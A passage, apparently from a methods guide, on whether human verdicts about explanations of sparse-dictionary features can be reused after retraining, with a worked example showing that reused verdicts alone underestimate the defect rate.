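If 30% of the features in the running example had a counterpart after retraining, about 300 of the 1,000 verdicts would be candidates for reuse. The team can first match the features by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition and check that each pair is active on the same passages, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart. It then copies the old explanation to the new feature, because the verdict applies only to that explanation. Finally, people review 50 randomly chosen matched features to estimate how often the old verdict still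 holds.

Reused verdicts can't replace a new random sample, because they cover only matched features. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more dictionaries had higher explanation scores on average, so matched features may have fewer defective explanations. If 30% of the new dictionary's features were matched, and the defect rate were 6% among those and 15% among the rest, the overall rate would be 12.3%, but an estimate from the reused verdicts alone would be 6%.

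Other results of the first review are easier to keep. The defect rates of the old strata can guide the first allocation for the new dictionary, and the planted cases can still test reviewers. The team can also train a judge on verdicts stored with their passages and explanations, then check it against fresh human verdicts before using it on the new features. A team that reviews neurons can keep its verdicts as long as the model doesn't change.
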